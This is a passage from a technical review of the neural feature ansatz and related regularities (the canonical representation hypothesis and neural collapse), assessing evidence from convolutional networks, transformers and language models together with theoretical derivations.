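Two studies led by Daniel Beaglehole contain most of the detailed evidence on layers with shared weights. The 2023 convolutional study covers image classifiers, and *Feature learning as alignment* adds a small language model. The evidence for recurrent networks is limited to a general claim in the abstract of the 2024 *Science* paper.

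### Image classifiers trained on ImageNet

In the convolutional study, Beaglehole and colleagues first examined AlexNet, all the VGG networks and all the ResNets from the PyTorch library, each already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet and the VGGs are stacks of convolutional layers with a few fully connected layers at the end. ResNets can be much deeper and have skip connections. For each layer they measured, the researchers computed the AGOP from patch gradients and its Pearson correlation with $W^\top W$.

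The correlation was above 0.9 in all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and all ten of VGG13. Across the collection, the average correlation was above 0.9 in most cases. The values for single layers appear only in bar charts, so it is hard to say how far the exceptions fall below 0.9.

These results are impressive because nobody designed the networks to pass this test. They were trained with data augmentation, hand-tuned schedules and, in many cases, batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch of examples. They also started from ordinary initial weights, not the tiny ones used in the main 2022 experiments.

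The coverage of ResNets is thinner because Beaglehole and colleagues measured only the first convolution in each residual block, to save computation. In ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNets, that convolution has a 1-by-1 window, so its "patch" is the list of channel values at a single position. They did not measure the second convolution in the block, which combines neighbouring positions. The 50 correlations from ResNet-152, one per block, therefore test layers that reuse their weights across the image without combining neighbouring positions.

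The study has two controls. In the first, the trained $W^\top W$ was far from the initial one. PyTorch distributes only the final weights of these models, so the "initial" matrix is presumably a fresh random draw rather than the actual starting point. The second control is more useful because it shows that training raises the feature correlation, which was lower in randomly initialized ResNets than in trained ones. On ImageNet, this control covers only the ResNets, not AlexNet or the VGGs.

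Neither control measures how much of the final score comes from the factor $W$ that both matrices contain. Take the last convolutional layer of a VGG network, which has 512 filters and patches with $3 \times 3 \times 512 = 4{,}608$ entries. If the filters were perpendicular and equally strong, a cosine similarity of 0.9 would need $K$ to have a spread equivalent to about 415 filters with equal weight:

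$$\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)} = 0.9^2 \times 512 \approx 415 .$$

That is a very even spread, and $K$ was far less even in the fully connected network trained on the five-coordinate task. But an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs and sums gradients over many positions, both of which could make $K$ more even. The study does not report the eigenvalues of $K$, which would show whether alignment is needed to explain the scores.

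Beaglehole and colleagues also compared the matrices visually. They cut an image into patches, multiplied each patch by the square root of the matrix, and plotted the length of the result at the patch's location. For VGG11 and AlexNet, $W^\top W$ and the AGOP gave similar pictures, and both highlighted edges in the early layers. This resemblance adds little evidence beyond the correlations, because $G = W^\top K W$, so filters that respond to edges will tend to make the AGOP respond to edges too. Their convolutional kernel machines are better evidence, since they have no trained filters and their AGOPs still pick out edges.

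### SimpleNet, patch size and pooling

The second set of measurements used SimpleNet, a plain deep convolutional network that Beaglehole and colleagues trained themselves on five datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 97.0% |
| SVHN | House numbers | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 76.6% |
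| ImageNet32 | ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels | 51.5% |

They describe the correlations as consistently high across layers on all five datasets, including ImageNet32. The network misclassifies almost half of the ImageNet32 test images, so the two matrices can match closely even when the network is inaccurate.

SimpleNet is a weaker test of initialization than the ImageNet networks. Its convolutional weights started with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the researchers trained it with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero. Both choices help erase the random starting weights, so the SimpleNet results extend the evidence to more datasets but not to less favourable training conditions.

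In the third set, Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether details of the architecture matter. They trained shallow convolutional networks on ten datasets, including images of digits, traffic signs, textures, aircraft and tissue slides. They varied the window size and the type of pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs by taking their maximum or average. All the networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) with the Adam optimizer. To compare results, they used cosine similarity, averaged over the datasets, instead of the Pearson correlation used in the other two sets.

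Larger windows lowered the similarity slightly. Max pooling gave higher similarity than average pooling or no pooling. The researchers note that the settings with the best match, a 3-by-3 window and max pooling, are also those of state-of-the-art convolutional networks. This is suggestive at most, since ResNets use max pooling only once, near the input, and average pooling at the end. Window size also changes the measurement. On a colour image, a 3-by-3 patch has 27 entries and a 7-by-7 patch has 147, so the same number of filters covers a much smaller share of the possible directions in the larger patch.

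This experiment is still the best-controlled architectural comparison in the study, because the datasets, optimizer and statistic stay the same while the architecture changes. It suggests that the ansatz is not very sensitive to window size.

### VGG-11 and a GPT model during training

A correlation measured after training doesn't show how it arose. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and colleagues tracked it throughout training in fully connected networks, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and a GPT model (a transformer that predicts the next token) on the works of Shakespeare. They initialized all of them with large weights, which makes the ansatz harder to satisfy. For the GPT model, they measured the query, key and value matrices of each attention block separately.

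The paper reports both the ordinary (uncentred) cosine similarity and the centred one. The centred similarity was consistently higher in all three kinds of network. The gap was largest early in training and in the deeper layers of VGG-11 and the GPT model. Late in training, the uncentred similarity converged to the centred one in most experiments. The paper plots these results but gives no values for individual layers. The VGG-11 curves average three runs with different random seeds, while the GPT curves do not.

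The uncentred similarity lags because the initial weights dominate $W^\top W$ early in training. Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and 64 units and starts at $W_0 = I$, and the output depends on a single direction $v$ of unit length, so that $K = vv^\top$. Training strengthens that direction by an amount $s$, so the change in the weights is $\bar W = s\,vv^\top$. The centred similarity is then exactly 1 for any $s$ above zero, while the uncentred one is

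$$\cos(F, G) = \frac{(1+s)^2}{\sqrt{(1+s)^4 + 63}} .$$

| Strengthening $s$ | Size of the change relative to $W_0$ | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.90 | 1 |

The uncentred similarity climbs from 0.13 to 0.90 even though the direction of the weight change stays fixed. A rising curve may therefore reflect only that the learned part of the weights has grown larger than the random part. Beaglehole and colleagues explain their curves this way and confirm that the weights in their experiments moved far from initialization.

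Centred similarity is also close to its maximum near the start of training, when the network has had little time to learn the task. A high value therefore does not show that the network has learned good features, but it does show that the weight updates line up with the network's current sensitivities from the beginning.

Different query and key matrices can produce the same attention scores, so a low similarity in either one would not mean that the attention head had failed to find useful features. The three matrices measured, for queries, keys and values, also hold only about a quarter of the weights in a standard GPT block. The two feed-forward matrices hold about two thirds. They are ordinary fully connected layers that apply the same weights to each token's vector separately, so measuring them would isolate the effect of weight sharing from the effects of attention.

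### Claims about other transformers and recurrent networks

The *Science* paper *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* makes the broadest claim, that the AGOP also captures features learned by transformer language models and recurrent networks. Its abstract names no particular models, tasks or layers and gives no correlations. "Captures features" is also looser than the ansatz, which requires a match in every weight matrix. Agreement in a single layer could be enough to justify the looser wording.

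Later papers give some idea of what the claim covers. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and colleagues cite the *Science* paper for the form of the ansatz in attention layers. Boix-Adsera and colleagues credit it with validating the ansatz on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, but do not list recurrent networks. Mikhail Belkin, a co-author of the *Science* paper, more modestly described the mechanism in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?* as "explaining at least some of how" networks, including large language models, selectively pay attention.

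For recurrent networks, it is unclear whether the claim is about the input matrix $U$ or the hidden-state matrix $W$. $W$ is the harder case for the ansatz. We would learn little about recurrence from a match in $U$ alone, because $U$ resembles the first layer of a fully connected network.

The evidence on vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, is also indirect. Beaglehole and colleagues say in their introduction that the two matrices are highly correlated in all layers of vision transformers, VGG and GPT-family models, but they give no figures for this. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the ansatz on real images in 2025, they used fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10.

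### What changes along with the architecture

| Architecture | Task | Input space | Optimizer and initial weights | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG13 | ImageNet | Patches | Pretrained, standard recipes | Pearson | Above 0.9 in every convolutional layer |
| All VGGs and ResNets | ImageNet | Patches; in ResNets, first convolution of each block only | Pretrained, standard recipes | Pearson | Average above 0.9 in most cases |
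| SimpleNet | Five image datasets | Patches | Adadelta, weight decay, very small initial weights | Pearson | Consistently high |
| Shallow convolutional networks | Ten image datasets | Patches | Adam, small initial weights | Cosine | Highest with max pooling, slightly lower with larger windows |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | Patches | Large initial weights | Cosine, centred and uncentred | Centred higher, especially early and in deeper layers |
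| GPT model | Shakespeare | Token vectors, separately for queries, keys and values | Large initial weights | Cosine, centred and uncentred | Centred higher, especially early and in deeper layers |
| Transformer language models, recurrent networks | Unnamed in the abstract | Unnamed in the abstract | Unnamed in the abstract | None in the abstract | Qualitative claim only |

Any two of the main architectures in this table differ in task, training method or statistic. If the GPT model scored lower than AlexNet, the cause could be attention, but it could equally be the use of text instead of photographs, large initial weights, or the use of cosine similarity instead of Pearson correlation. Mallinar and colleagues note that the exact similarity depends on the initialization, dataset and training procedure as well as the architecture.

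Experiments on fully connected networks show that these other factors can matter a great deal. In one of them, Beaglehole and colleagues changed only the optimizer. With large initial weights and standard training on the five-coordinate task, the network's $W^\top W$ stayed close to the identity and the uncentred similarity failed to develop. They then used a rule that fixes how far each layer moves at every step:

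$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \eta\, C_\ell\, \frac{\nabla_{W_\ell}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{W_\ell}\mathcal{L}\|} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C_\ell$ sets the speed of layer $\ell$. With a speed of 500 in the first layer and 0.002 in the others, both similarities came close to 1 at every initial scale tested. Whether an architecture satisfies the ansatz can therefore depend on the optimizer.

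The data can have a large effect too. Beaglehole and colleagues built a family of artificial datasets to reduce the agreement between the two matrices at the start of training. Each dataset mixes two groups of examples, and the directions that dominate one group are weak in the other. Varying the proportions of the two groups changed how well the first movements of the centred matrices agreed, even with the same network and initial weights. A difference between a text model and an image model could therefore come entirely from the statistics of text and images.

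The right exponent may also depend on depth. Tansley and colleagues prove that in linear networks with $L$ layers, under suitable initial conditions, the first layer's $W^\top W$ is proportional to $G^{1/L}$. Suppose two networks satisfy this relation exactly, both with $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$. If the first has two layers, its $W^\top W \propto \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, and the cosine similarity with $G$ rounds to 1.00. If the second has ten layers, its $W^\top W \propto \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.63)$, and the similarity is 0.85. Using the same exponent for both would therefore make the deeper network appear to fit the ansatz less well.

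Nonlinear networks need not follow the $1/L$ rule, and papers are inconsistent about which exponent to use for convolutions. The formula in the convolutional study has exponent 1, but *FACT*, the conference version of the paper by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, cites that study among the works that suggest 1/2. Reporting the correlation over a range of exponents would remove the ambiguity.

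This confounding makes it impossible to rank the architectures, but it is less of a problem for the claim that the regularity occurs in convolutional networks. High correlations appeared in networks with different depths, datasets, optimizers and initial weights, so a single training setup probably doesn't explain them. The shared factor $W$ is a more serious concern because it is present in all of these networks.

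The measurements also don't establish the direction of cause. The two matrices could come to match because the weights adapt to the directions that affect the output, or because the later layers adapt to the directions the weights already amplify. Beaglehole and colleagues tested the second possibility by holding a layer's weights at their initial values in the formula and using only the change in the gradients at the layer's output. The resulting similarity fell during training, which suggests that the later layers were not adapting to the initial weights. The test used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and artificial Gaussian data, but the same calculation would work for a convolutional or attention layer, given the initial weights and checkpoints from training.

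## Two other regularities measured across architectures

The neural feature ansatz relates a layer's weights to the network's gradients. Two other proposed regularities also involve the layer's representations, the vectors that enter and leave it for each example. The canonical representation hypothesis relates representations, weights and gradients within a layer. Neural collapse describes how a classifier's representations cluster by class, mostly in layers near the output.

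### The canonical representation hypothesis

Let $h_a$ be a layer's input and $h_b = Wh_a$ its output before the nonlinearity, and let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the negative gradients of the loss with respect to each. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, compare three matrices on each side of the layer:

| | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | $H_a = \mathbb{E}[h_a h_a^\top]$ | $H_b = \mathbb{E}[h_b h_b^\top]$ |
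| Loss gradients | $S_a = \mathbb{E}[g_a g_a^\top]$ | $S_b = \mathbb{E}[g_b g_b^\top]$ |
| Weights | $W^\top W$ | $WW^\top$ |

The hypothesis is that after training, the three matrices in each column are proportional to one another. Each of the two columns contains three pairs of matrices, so there are six alignments in total. If all six hold exactly, the layer passes on some directions at equal strength and discards the rest.

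The argument for the hypothesis rests on a balance between weight decay, which shrinks representations, and gradient noise, which expands them. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\gamma$, a training step on one example changes $W$ by $\eta(g_b h_a^\top - \gamma W)$. Ziyin and colleagues calculate the average effect of such steps on $H_b$ and set it to zero, since representations should stop changing at the end of training:

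$$0 = \underbrace{z\left(\mathbb{E}[g_b h_b^\top] + \mathbb{E}[h_b g_b^\top]\right)}_{\text{learning}} - \underbrace{2\gamma H_b}_{\text{weight decay}} + \underbrace{\eta z^2 S_b}_{\text{noise}} .$$

Here $z$ is the squared length of $h_a$, which they assume is about the same for every example. Two more conditions turn this balance into alignments. At a minimum of the loss with weight decay, the average step is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[g_b h_a^\top] = \gamma W$ and therefore $\mathbb{E}[g_b h_b^\top] = \gamma WW^\top$. If $WW^\top$ has also stopped changing on average, then $z S_b = \gamma^2 WW^\top$. Substituting both into the balance gives

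$$H_b = z\left(1 + \tfrac{\eta\gamma}{2}\right) WW^\top, \qquad S_b = \frac{\gamma^2}{z}\, WW^\top .$$

A similar calculation applies to the input side. It does not depend on the loss function or the rest of the network, so Ziyin and colleagues expect the alignments to be common.

The two extra conditions are hard to satisfy together, because they imply that every step is zero, not just the average step. If this held exactly with one example per step, $W$ would equal $g_b h_a^\top/\gamma$ for every example and so would have rank one. The result can therefore hold only approximately in a layer that uses several directions. Ziyin and colleagues recognise this conflict and consider it the main reason the alignments break, especially in early layers.

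Weight sharing adds another difficulty. If the layer applies $W$ at many positions, a training step changes the output at position $p$ by the sum of $g_q(h_q^\top h_p)$ over all positions $q$, so the single number $z$ no longer summarises the change. The same kind of cross terms complicate the ansatz. Ziyin and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to fully connected layers and leave other layer types to future work.

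### What replaces the alignments when they break

Ziyin and colleagues prove that if at least one alignment survives on each side, the matrices become powers of one another within a subspace. They call this the polynomial alignment hypothesis. Suppose $S_b \propto WW^\top$. The chain rule gives $S_a = W^\top S_b W$, so

$$S_a \propto (W^\top W)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^\top W \propto S_a^{1/2} .$$

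Many tests of the neural feature ansatz use this same square root, but with output gradients instead of loss gradients. If instead $H_a \propto W^\top W$ and $H_b \propto S_b$, then $H_b = WH_aW^\top \propto (WW^\top)^2$, and the same steps give an exponent of 1/3. The right exponent could therefore differ between layers of the same network.

This flexibility also makes the theory harder to refute, because six alignments that can each hold or fail allow 64 combinations. Ziyin and colleagues support the theory by noting that nearly all the positive exponents they observed lie between 1/3 and 3, but that range is wide enough to include most relationships one might expect.

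### The equivariant ansatz

The alignment of loss gradients with weights on the input side is

$$W^\top W \propto S_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{h_a}\ell\;\nabla_{h_a}\ell^\top\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Ziyin and colleagues call it the equivariant neural feature ansatz, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues later compared it with FACT, their exact formula for $W^\top W$.

The name refers to a weakness in the original ansatz. Suppose a network predicts two outputs, each from its own input coordinate with slope 1, so that the AGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$. If the second output is multiplied by 10 after the last layer and divided by 10 in the loss, training produces the same weights, but the AGOP becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$. If $W^\top W$ is the identity, its cosine similarity with the AGOP falls from 1 to 0.71. The loss gradients don't change, so the equivariant ansatz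 is unaffected.

The two versions agree if the loss gradient at the output, multiplied by its own transpose, is proportional to the identity. That product has rank one for a single example, so with several outputs it can be proportional to the identity only when averaged over examples. Even then, the versions agree only if examples with large errors do not have unusual gradients in the layer.

### Tests of the alignments

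Ziyin and colleagues measured alignment by Pearson correlation, after scaling each vector to unit length and subtracting the mean.

| Network and task | Layers measured | Alignments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, classifying CIFAR-10 | Two fully connected layers at the end | All six | Above 0.7 early in training, then rising |
| ResNet-18, learning from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without labels | Three convolutional, two fully connected | Representations with gradients | Good in fully connected layers, weaker in convolutional ones |
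| Six-layer transformer, predicting web text | Outputs of attention heads | Representations with gradients | Above all three baselines |
| Six-layer fully connected network, synthetic regression | Hidden layers | All six | Strong with large weight decay, partial with small |

The ResNet classifier is a convolutional network, but the evidence for all six alignments comes from its fully connected layers. In the ResNet trained without labels, smaller batches and stronger weight decay improved the alignment, as expected from an argument based on noise and decay.

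The transformer had 100 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Ziyin and colleagues treated every token as a separate example. The alignment between representations and gradients exceeded the alignment between different heads, the alignment between a head's initial and current representations, and a random baseline of about 0.14. The eigenvalues of $H_b$ grew roughly as the cube of those of $S_b$ in the first layer and as the square in the second, and the two were proportional in the later layers plotted. Since the comparison did not include the weights, it does not test the equivariant ansatz in a transformer.

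$W^\top W$ and the AGOP share the factor $W$, which can make them correlate for trivial reasons. $H_b$ and $S_b$ share no such factor, so a high correlation between them is less likely to have a trivial cause.

The fully connected experiment has the same problem. With small weight decay, the strongest alignments were between $H_b$ and $WW^\top$ on the output side and between $S_a$ and $W^\top W$ on the input side. (One passage of the paper names a different input-side pair, but the derivation and the plots both support this one.) Ziyin and colleagues predicted this pattern because $S_b$ and $H_a$ are only of order $\gamma^2$ relative to the weights, and training may take impractically long to align matrices of such different sizes. But $H_b = WH_aW^\top$ and $S_a = W^\top S_b W$, so the two strongest alignments are exactly those between matrices that share a factor of $W$. A control with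 randomized eigenvectors would show how much of the pattern the shared factor explains.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, in image classifiers that continued to train after they had fitted every training label. In its usual form it has four parts:

- Within-class variation shrinks, so that all images of cats produce nearly the same final representation.
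- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. Three classes end up at 120 degrees to one another. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$, and the arrangement is a simplex.
- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

At the final layer, neural collapse is more informative than the neural feature ansatz. The outputs are $f = Wh$, so the AGOP summed over outputs is exactly $W^\top W$, and the ansatz holds with exponent 1 even in an untrained network. Neural collapse also requires the representations to have a particular structure, which training has to produce. Ziyin and colleagues prove that collapse is equivalent to their six alignments at the final layer of a classifier that fits its labels perfectly, provided that the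 average outer product of the loss gradients at the output is proportional to the identity. In their version of collapse, the class means are perpendicular.

### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token that could come next. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers usually see collapse, and language breaks all of them. They trained 230 transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

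| Usual condition | TinyStories |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than the representation has dimensions | 29,233 tokens in 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
| Equally common classes | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| Similar inputs belong to the same class | Three quarters of the stories that open with "Once upon a time" continue with a comma, and the rest do not |
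| Training continues long past zero error | 1 to 10 passes through the data |

The first mismatch rules out a perfect simplex, because a 1,024-dimensional space can hold at most 1,025 vectors in that arrangement. The third mismatch prevents complete collapse, because a model cannot place one context at the means of two different tokens.

Wu and Papyan still found partial collapse. Within-class variability fell as models trained for longer and as they became larger, more with width than with depth. The class means spread more evenly over a sphere, and the model's predictions agreed more often with the nearest class mean. The average similarity between the means fell, but similarity varied more from pair to pair, so the means did not approach a simplex. The output weights did not come to align with the class means either.

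To separate collapse from model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Validation loss was related to agreement with the nearest mean ($R^2 = 0.49$, $p = 0.0001$) and to even spread ($R^2 = 0.49$, $p = 0.0002$). It was much more weakly related to within-class variability ($R^2 = 0.19$, $p = 0.0485$), and a p-value that close to 0.05 is weak evidence when seven measures are tested.

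Wu and Papyan's measure of variability is also a concern, because it depends on the scale of the representations. The standard measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance twice, to emphasise pairs of tokens that are easy to confuse. Doubling the length of every representation therefore cuts their measure to a quarter but leaves the standard one unchanged. They report that the class means grow longer with width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may be a change of scale.

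Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that a measure apparently of the same form had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of his work. He replaced it with shares of the total variance, which do not depend on scale, and calculated them for 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance lay among contexts with the same next token. In GPT-2 XL, which he treats as a degenerate case, the share was 69%. The shares showed no consistent trend between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

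Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context and is not unfinished collapse. He groups tokens into categories and proves, for categories of two tokens, that representations must vary within a category if the context affects which of its tokens comes next. His measurements support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The information in the context tracked the distance between the mean representations of different tokens in a category, but this separation accounts for only 4% to 13% of the variance in most models. The information did not track total variance, so the theory leaves the largest share unexplained.

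*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best possible solutions for regularized ResNets and transformers are approximately collapsed, and that the collapse tightens with depth. A few passes through a text corpus may not bring a transformer close to that optimum, so the results above don't show that attention itself prevents collapse.

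### From the AGOP to deep neural collapse

Collapse can also develop gradually through a network's hidden layers, a pattern known as deep neural collapse. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník, Mondelli and Belkin argue that multiplication by the AGOP can cause it. Suppose a linear predictor $f(x) = \beta^\top x$ fits every label $y$ exactly. Its AGOP is $\beta\beta^\top$, and multiplying an example by it gives

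$$\beta\beta^\top x = \beta y .$$

The result depends only on the label, so all examples of a class land on the same point after one multiplication.

"Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse" tests its proposed mechanism in Deep RFM, a stack of recursive feature machines. Each layer fits a kernel machine, multiplies the data by the square root of that machine's average gradient outer product (AGOP), and then applies an untrained random nonlinear map. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the data had almost completely collapsed after 18 layers. The AGOP step produced all of the reduction in within-class variability, and the random map partly reversed it. The paper also proves that, for high-dimensional data and nearly linear kernels, collapse proceeds exponentially with depth, up to a small error.

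The evidence in ordinary networks is less direct. The same study trained fully connected networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but replaced the classifiers of the two convolutional networks with five fully connected layers and measured collapse only in those layers. It split each weight matrix as $W = USV^\top$, where $SV^\top$ determines $W^\top W$ and $U$ rotates the result. Most of the fall in within-class variability came from $SV^\top$ and little from the ReLU. Since a rotation can't change this measure, the result shows only that the weights reduce variability more than the ReLU does, which would be true of many weight matrices that separate classes. The link to the AGOP depends on the ansatz, and the correlation between $W^\top W$ and the square root of the AGOP averaged only 0.74 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for the fully connected network on MNIST.

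The argument also depends on small initial weights, because the ansatz holds most consistently with them. The study scaled the initial weights of the hidden layers to 0.2 or 0.3. With these weights, within-class variation shrank through the layers, but the class means spread evenly only in the last layer. Earlier studies that found an even spread in hidden layers had used large initial weights. Small initial weights therefore favour the AGOP explanation but hinder the even spread of class means, which is the other half of deep neural collapse.

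### Comparison with the neural feature ansatz

So far, the canonical representation hypothesis has held less well beyond fully connected networks than the neural feature ansatz has. The ansatz reached correlations above 0.9 in the convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG13, while the alignment of representations with gradients, which the hypothesis predicts, was weaker in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. The shared factor $W$ raises the correlation only for the ansatz, which may explain some of the gap.

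For neural collapse, the task seems to matter more than the architecture. Convolutional image classifiers show it clearly at their final layer, and the obstacles to it in language modelling would affect a fully connected or recurrent network as much as a transformer. Researchers could separate the effects of attention from those of language by training a transformer on balanced, unambiguous classes and a fully connected network on next-token prediction.

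## What the theory assumes about architecture

Measurements on trained networks mix the effects of architecture with those of task, optimizer and initialization. Derivations of the neural feature ansatz can partly separate them, because each derivation has a step that works for some architectures and not for others. Researchers have derived the ansatz for a single gradient step, for the first moments of training and for networks without nonlinearities. They have also found an exact formula for $W^\top W$ that holds once training has converged. (The extensions to weight sharing and the small worked examples below are this report's own calculations.)

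### One gradient step from zero

In the convolutional study, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the ansatz holds exactly after one step of gradient descent on the squared error. The proof assumes that the filters and the network's output are initially zero, and that the gradient of the output with respect to $Wh_p$ is the same nonzero vector $\delta$ at every patch $p$.

With $W = 0$ the network predicts zero for every example, so its error on example $i$ is the label $y_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

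$$W = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{m} y_i\,\delta\, h_p(x_i)^\top = \eta\,\delta s^\top, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{m} y_i\, h_p(x_i).$$

Every filter is now a multiple of the single vector $s$. The single-example argument for fully connected networks then applies with $s$ in place of the example, so $W^\top W$ and the AGOP are both proportional to $ss^\top$, unless the AGOP is zero.

The proof also works if the gradients are parallel but differ in size, so that $\delta_p(x_i) = c_{ip}\,\delta$. The numbers $c_{ip}$ become weights in the sum that defines $s$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The theorem would therefore still hold for a network that gives the centre of the image more weight than the edges.

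If the gradients point in different directions, $W$ is a sum of several different products and the proof fails. Take one example with patches $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (1, 1)$, output gradients $\delta_1 = (2, 0)$ and $\delta_2 = (0, 1)$, and a linear network after the filters. One step with $\eta y = 1$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

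These matrices have different eigenvectors, so no exponent makes them proportional. Their cosine similarity is still 0.97, so this score can stay close to 1 even when the theorem does not hold for an architecture.

Whether the gradients are parallel depends on what follows the convolution. Averaging the filter outputs over the whole image gives every patch the same gradient. Flattening the final feature map into a fully connected layer, as AlexNet and the VGG networks do, gives each location its own output weights and usually its own gradient direction. Beaglehole and colleagues give an example that meets their conditions, a network with tanh units whose later layers start as constant matrices.

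Several common components fall outside the theorem altogether:

- ReLU units and max pooling have no derivative when all their inputs are zero. Max pooling gave the highest similarity in the measurements on shallow convolutional networks, so this theorem can't be the explanation.
- A skip connection carries information about the example past $W$. The output gradient can then differ between examples even when $W = 0$.
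- In attention, the gradient at a query is a mixture of the keys, which depend on the tokens. If the query and key matrices both start at zero, both gradients vanish and neither matrix moves.

$W^\top W$ and the AGOP still match after Adam's first step, but on the direction $\mathrm{sign}(s)$ instead of $s$. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, in the direction that lowers the loss. This replaces $\delta s^\top$ with $\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\,\mathrm{sign}(s)^\top$, which still has rank one. The theorem guarantees agreement because only one direction is available, so the agreement is little evidence that the direction is a good feature.

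Real networks start from random weights. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what one step does from such a start, in networks without nonlinearities and in the limit of infinite width. They track the matrix of similarities between examples at each layer. If $K_x$ is that matrix for the raw inputs and $y$ is the list of labels, the step changes it at layer $\ell$ to

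$$K_x + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\, y y^\top K_x, \qquad d_\ell = 1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + \ell^2 .$$

The added term measures how far each pair of examples lies along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the fully connected version of $s$. So the direction in the one-step theorem also appears in every layer when the initial weights are random. It is stronger in deeper layers, since $d_\ell$ is 1 in the first layer and 55 in the fifth. The result is about representations and does not compare $W^\top W$ with the AGOP. Bhandarkar and Hanin also find that the step improves prediction only if the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new features never beat a well-tuned linear predictor on the original inputs.

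### The first moments of training

In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and colleagues avoid assuming that the weights start at zero by studying only the change in the weights, $\bar W$, which always starts at zero. They do assume gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and a fully connected layer in a network with one output.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs, $\Delta$ the matrix whose rows are the output gradients $\delta(x_i)$, and $R$ the diagonal matrix of the loss's derivatives with respect to each prediction. The weights then change at the rate $\dot W = -\Delta^\top R X$. The matrix $K$ in the factorization $G = W^\top K W$ is $\Delta^\top\Delta$ up to a constant factor. The argument also uses the $n \times n$ matrix $\mathcal{K} = \Delta\Delta^\top$, whose entries are the inner products of the output gradients for each pair of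 examples.

At the start, $\bar W^\top\bar W$ and $\bar W^\top K\bar W$ are both zero, and so are their first derivatives with respect to time. The second derivatives are

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,\bar W^\top \bar W = 2X^\top R\,\mathcal{K}\,R X, \qquad \frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,\bar W^\top K\bar W = 2X^\top R\,\mathcal{K}^2 R X .$$

The inputs and the errors enter both expressions in the same way. This explains how training on a loss can produce a relation that doesn't contain the loss. The expressions differ only by an extra factor of $\mathcal{K}$ on the AGOP side.

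If $\mathcal{K}^2$ is proportional to $\mathcal{K}$, the centred correlation starts at exactly 1. This happens when the output gradients are parallel, because $\mathcal{K}$ then has rank one, and the square of a symmetric rank-one matrix is a multiple of that matrix. Parallel output gradients therefore make both this argument and the one-step theorem exact. When $\mathcal{K}^2$ is not proportional to $\mathcal{K}$, the extra factor of $\mathcal{K}$ exaggerates the strongest directions. Suppose 64 examples have perpendicular inputs of unit length and equal errors, and $\mathcal{K}$ is diagonal with one entry of 8 and 63 entries of 1. The centred cosine similarity then starts at 0.79.

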